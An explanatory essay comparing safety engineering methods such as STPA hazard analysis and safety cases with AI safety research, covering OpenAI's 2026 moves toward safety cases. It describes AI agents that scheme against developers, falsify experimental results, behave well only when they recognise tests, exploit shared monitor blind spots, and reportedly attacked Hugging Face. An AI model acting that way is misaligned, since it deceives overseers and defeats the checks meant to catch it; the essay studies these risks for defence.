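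A second position is that AI safety needs more basic science. On this view, testing a model from the outside is like estimating the risk of a nuclear reactor without knowing nuclear physics. Safety engineers could answer that they have always had to judge systems before anyone uses them. Before a new reactor is switched on, for example, American nuclear regulators expect its designers to show that serious core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. But the designers know the physics and have long records of how pumps and valves fail, whereas AI researchers have nothing comparable for future models. Safety engineers can still help specify what a good safety argument would contain, even if nobody can yet supply all the evidence.

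Without users, researchers also have fewer people to correct them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. The paper treats the risk as serious but warns that researchers who already worry about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. When the pneumonia team found its asthma rule, doctors had enough experience to explain why asthmatics survived, but nobody has such experience with a scheming superhuman AI.

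### Hazard analysis before an accident

Safety engineers have methods for finding hazards in a design before anybody gets hurt. In many older methods, an engineer lists how each component could fail, or works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is instead based on the idea that accidents happen when a system loses control of a dangerous process, which is possible even if every part works as designed.

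*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four stages. The example below simplifies Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them | Loss: people lose control of the company's code. Hazard: the safeguards don't match what the agent can do |
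| 2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback they get | The safety team can stop the agent. Engineers give it tasks. It changes the code, and monitors report on it |
| 3. For each command, consider how it could be unsafe | The stop command never comes, comes when it would do harm, comes too late, or ends too soon |
| 4. Find out what could cause each unsafe command | It comes too late because a report sat in a queue, or because the rules require several approvals |

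The stop command is in time only if

$$t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{decision}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the terms are the time until staff receive an alert, the time they take to act on it, and the time the agent needs to do damage, all counted from the first sign of trouble. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the second half-hour begins when the first ends, they could meet both targets and still take an hour. An agent that needed 20 minutes to insert a harmful change would have finished 40 minutes earlier.

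No component has failed in this example, so a list of broken parts would not reveal the problem. The company could pause the agent automatically after an alert, or hold back its changes until a monitor checks them. OpenAI has since recommended automatic pauses during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google reported that it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the engineers had identified the defects beforehand. This is Google's own estimate, made in hindsight, and the service was not a frontier AI model (one of the most capable available). Still, the pilot suggests that the method can be worth the effort without a large team.

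Carlucci and colleagues also found that companies' published safety rules named somebody who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but no counterpart who could restrict it. The team worked from public documents and modelled a generic company, so a real company may have filled this gap without saying so publicly. They did not rank the hazards by importance, because doing so requires incident records and other data that only the companies have.

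### From a safety case to a research question

Hazard analysis produces a list of things that could go wrong, and a safety case is the argument that the developers have dealt with them. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries followed. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

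AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases around 2024. That year Anthropic published sketches of them and said that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It also said that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. Researchers could prove properties of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu because its networks are small and pilots' expectations can be written as formulas. A safety case can combine such proofs with test results and less formal reasoning.

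Breaking the main claim into smaller ones can reveal what researchers don't yet know how to show. A company might want an AI agent to run safety experiments but worry that the agent could secretly falsify the results.

1. State the claim and its setting. Over the next three months, the agent will not cause serious harm by falsifying results in this company's laboratory.
2. Ask what would make the claim true. Perhaps the agent can't falsify results convincingly, or the company would catch it, or it wouldn't try. Tests show that it can, and checking every result would take as long as doing the experiments without it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that it won't try.
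3. Divide that claim again, and look for evidence for each part.

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Does a method exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports honestly in tests | Experiments whose results the testers already know | Yes |
| It behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Ordinary tests can't establish this | No reliable one |
| It remains honest for three months | Repeated tests | Only if the second claim holds |

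4. Check whether a known technique could fill the gap. More of the same tests might seem to be enough, so it is worth working out what they would show.

Say the company starts with a 10% suspicion that the agent is deceptive. An honest agent passes every test. A deceptive one passes each test with probability $q$, independently of the others, because it usually recognises tests and behaves well in them. After $n$ passes,

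$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{0.1\,q^n}{0.1\,q^n + 0.9}$$

If $q$ is 0.9, fifty passes reduce the suspicion from 10% to about 0.06%, but if $q$ is 1, it stays at 10% however many passes there are. The company needs to know $q$ and can't learn it from the test results.

5. Turn the gap into a question that somebody can study. Here the question is how to estimate the chance that a deceptive model would pass a given test.

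Researchers can use existing models to start studying how to detect deception in future ones. They can plant a hidden goal in a model and see how often testers find it, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere did. They can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But deception that arises on its own may be harder to detect than planted deception, and later models may be better at recognising tests. A more basic question is what determines whether a finding about one model will hold for its successors.

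A 2024 proposal recommends using safety cases in this way to inspire basic research. It draws on Stokes's idea that practical needs can prompt fundamental work, and on the historian Peter Galison's idea of a "trading zone", where fields with different methods can cooperate without sharing a worldview. During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers worked on the same transmitters. The physicists saw them as an application of electromagnetic theory, while the engineers concentrated on getting the right output from a given input. Some physicists later applied the engineers' approach to quantum electrodynamics. A safety case could play a similar role. Regulators could turn parts of it into standards, applied researchers could design tests for its claims, and basic researchers could work on claims nobody knows how to test.

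One attempt, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), concerns an agent much like the one above, which might sabotage research inside an AI company. It reduces the safety argument to four key claims and sets out the research still needed to support it.

A safety case can replace users only in part of the loop. It can identify a need and help researchers restate it as a general problem, but nobody can try the resulting method on a system that doesn't exist. Physicists and engineers could find out that they were wrong by switching on a transmitter, whereas a safety case with a false assumption may look convincing until the system is running.

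People who write a safety case may also look mainly for evidence that supports it. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effects on how people reason, and would rather companies concentrated on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", meaning documents that merely confirm a decision. Feakins and colleagues respond that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. This would help, but somebody outside the project should still try to find flaws in the argument.

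### The distance between safety engineering and AI safety

In 2026, a systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines published an account of belonging to both communities. The engineer sees them moving apart, although they often face the same problem. For example, an engineer writing requirements for a robot has to assume that it will follow them literally and exploit any gaps. AI researchers call this behaviour specification gaming. The AI organisations the engineer had spoken to remained sceptical that systems safety methods applied to their work.

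The engineer faults both sides, saying that safety professionals often underestimate how new the problems are or refuse to take AI risk seriously. The engineer agrees with AI researchers that existing methods won't transfer unchanged, but thinks some of them then dismiss everything safety engineers know about independent checks and who has the authority to stop a project. This is one person's experience, so it can't show how common these attitudes are.

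Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object mainly that AI researchers write safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. They also object to writing separate cases for stages such as pre-training, since a choice at one stage affects the others. They criticise one AI paper for supporting a claim with evidence without explaining how the evidence supports it. They criticise another for recommending "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, as a companion to safety cases. Risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected them.

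Mylius makes a related complaint about companies, whose safety frameworks in 2025 mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but did not describe a systematic way to identify hazards. A safety case built on the resulting list of hazards could be well argued and still omit an important danger.

A small group of people has begun to bridge the gap. Fillingham co-wrote both the paper with Carlucci and another on STPA and loss of control, and both teams thank Mylius for advice. Because of these ties, their agreement that STPA is useful for AI is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected studies would be.

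Transformer describes the AI safety field as insular. Many of its researchers depend on a small circle of funders, publish on their own forums and know one another socially. One funder, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI. The article is mostly about the field's separation from universities and doesn't discuss safety engineers. But it quotes a researcher who finds it much easier to work with people he already knows, and that preference would keep engineers out too.

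AI safety researchers reply that they can't wait for academic review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the pace of AI development. Many academics also dismissed the field as fringe until recently, so safety researchers didn't entirely choose their isolation. These are reasonable answers to critics who want more journal articles but weaker answers to safety engineers, because a company can ask an engineer to criticise a safety argument without waiting for a conference.

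### Systems that adapt or deceive

AI researchers have a better reason to doubt that safety engineering will transfer. Its methods developed around machines whose behaviour stays much the same and whose parts fail at rates that engineers can measure. Suppose two monitors each miss one in 100 attempts at sabotage. The chance that both miss the same attempt is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

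Suppose two monitors each miss one in 100 of an AI agent's attempts at harmful actions. If the monitors fail independently, both will miss one attempt in 10,000. If they share the same blind spots, both will miss one in 100, and the second monitor adds nothing. Neither figure would apply if the agent learned about the blind spots and made only attempts that both monitors miss. Safety engineers don't face this problem with worn pumps, because wear doesn't exploit weaknesses in the backup system.

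Safeguards can also weaken together without any deception. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company under pressure to work faster might grant more exceptions to its access rules, remove alerts that rarely find anything, and leave its reviewers with more and more code to check. Each decision could be sensible, but together they could let the same problem get past every safeguard.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that traditional hazard analysis fits poorly with systems that learn and develop new abilities. They prefer STPA because it can identify hazards even when no part has failed, but they say no evidence can yet settle whether their framework could apply to artificial general intelligence. Their study examines a simple control system in operation and doesn't fully cover groups of AI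 agents or AI that changes its own training.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar limit in the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. Analysts using the method assume that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that adapts to evade its monitors would violate this assumption. STPA handles this case somewhat better, because an analyst can list a false report from the agent as a cause of a late stop command. The analysis would show where deception matters, but engineers would still need a way to detect it.

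Security engineers may have more to teach AI researchers about deception than safety engineers do, because they already deal with opponents who adapt. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and they think safety engineers would find a "national security safety case" surprising. But a deceptive model is more like an intruder than a faulty component, so AI researchers have good reason to borrow from both fields.

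It is also unclear how safe a system must be before it can be used. Engineers assess risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, so if the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability could seem to rule out any use of the system. British regulators generally require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a company to stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle could help with AI. But to apply it, a company must estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk, and for a deceptive model that depends on unknown quantities such as $q$.

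### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that had led to several incidents. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards", according to the Indian Express. OpenAI said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

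This is a commitment to work towards safety cases, which is weaker than a rule that no training run may continue without one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought carrying it out fully would greatly improve on current practice.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models two days later, after tightening security and cutting off internet access. It said it had fixed all the weaknesses METR and Redwood had found in its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes as of 22 October. Safety engineers would normally want an independent check before relying on such a claim.

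OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that safety cases had become part of the company's procedures by 18 November. The September guidelines had covered only one stage of training, but a model now needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. This partly answers the criticism from York that AI safety cases concentrate on release, which Feakins and colleagues made in March, before OpenAI's announcements. However, no full safety case for a frontier model appears to be public yet, so outside engineers can't judge the arguments.

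OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed common rules, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. For the first such level, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. They leave open who would enforce the limits.

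The levels would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more dangerous without reaching the perplexity at which its developer would have to show that it was safe. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which could let safety engineers help choose better measures.
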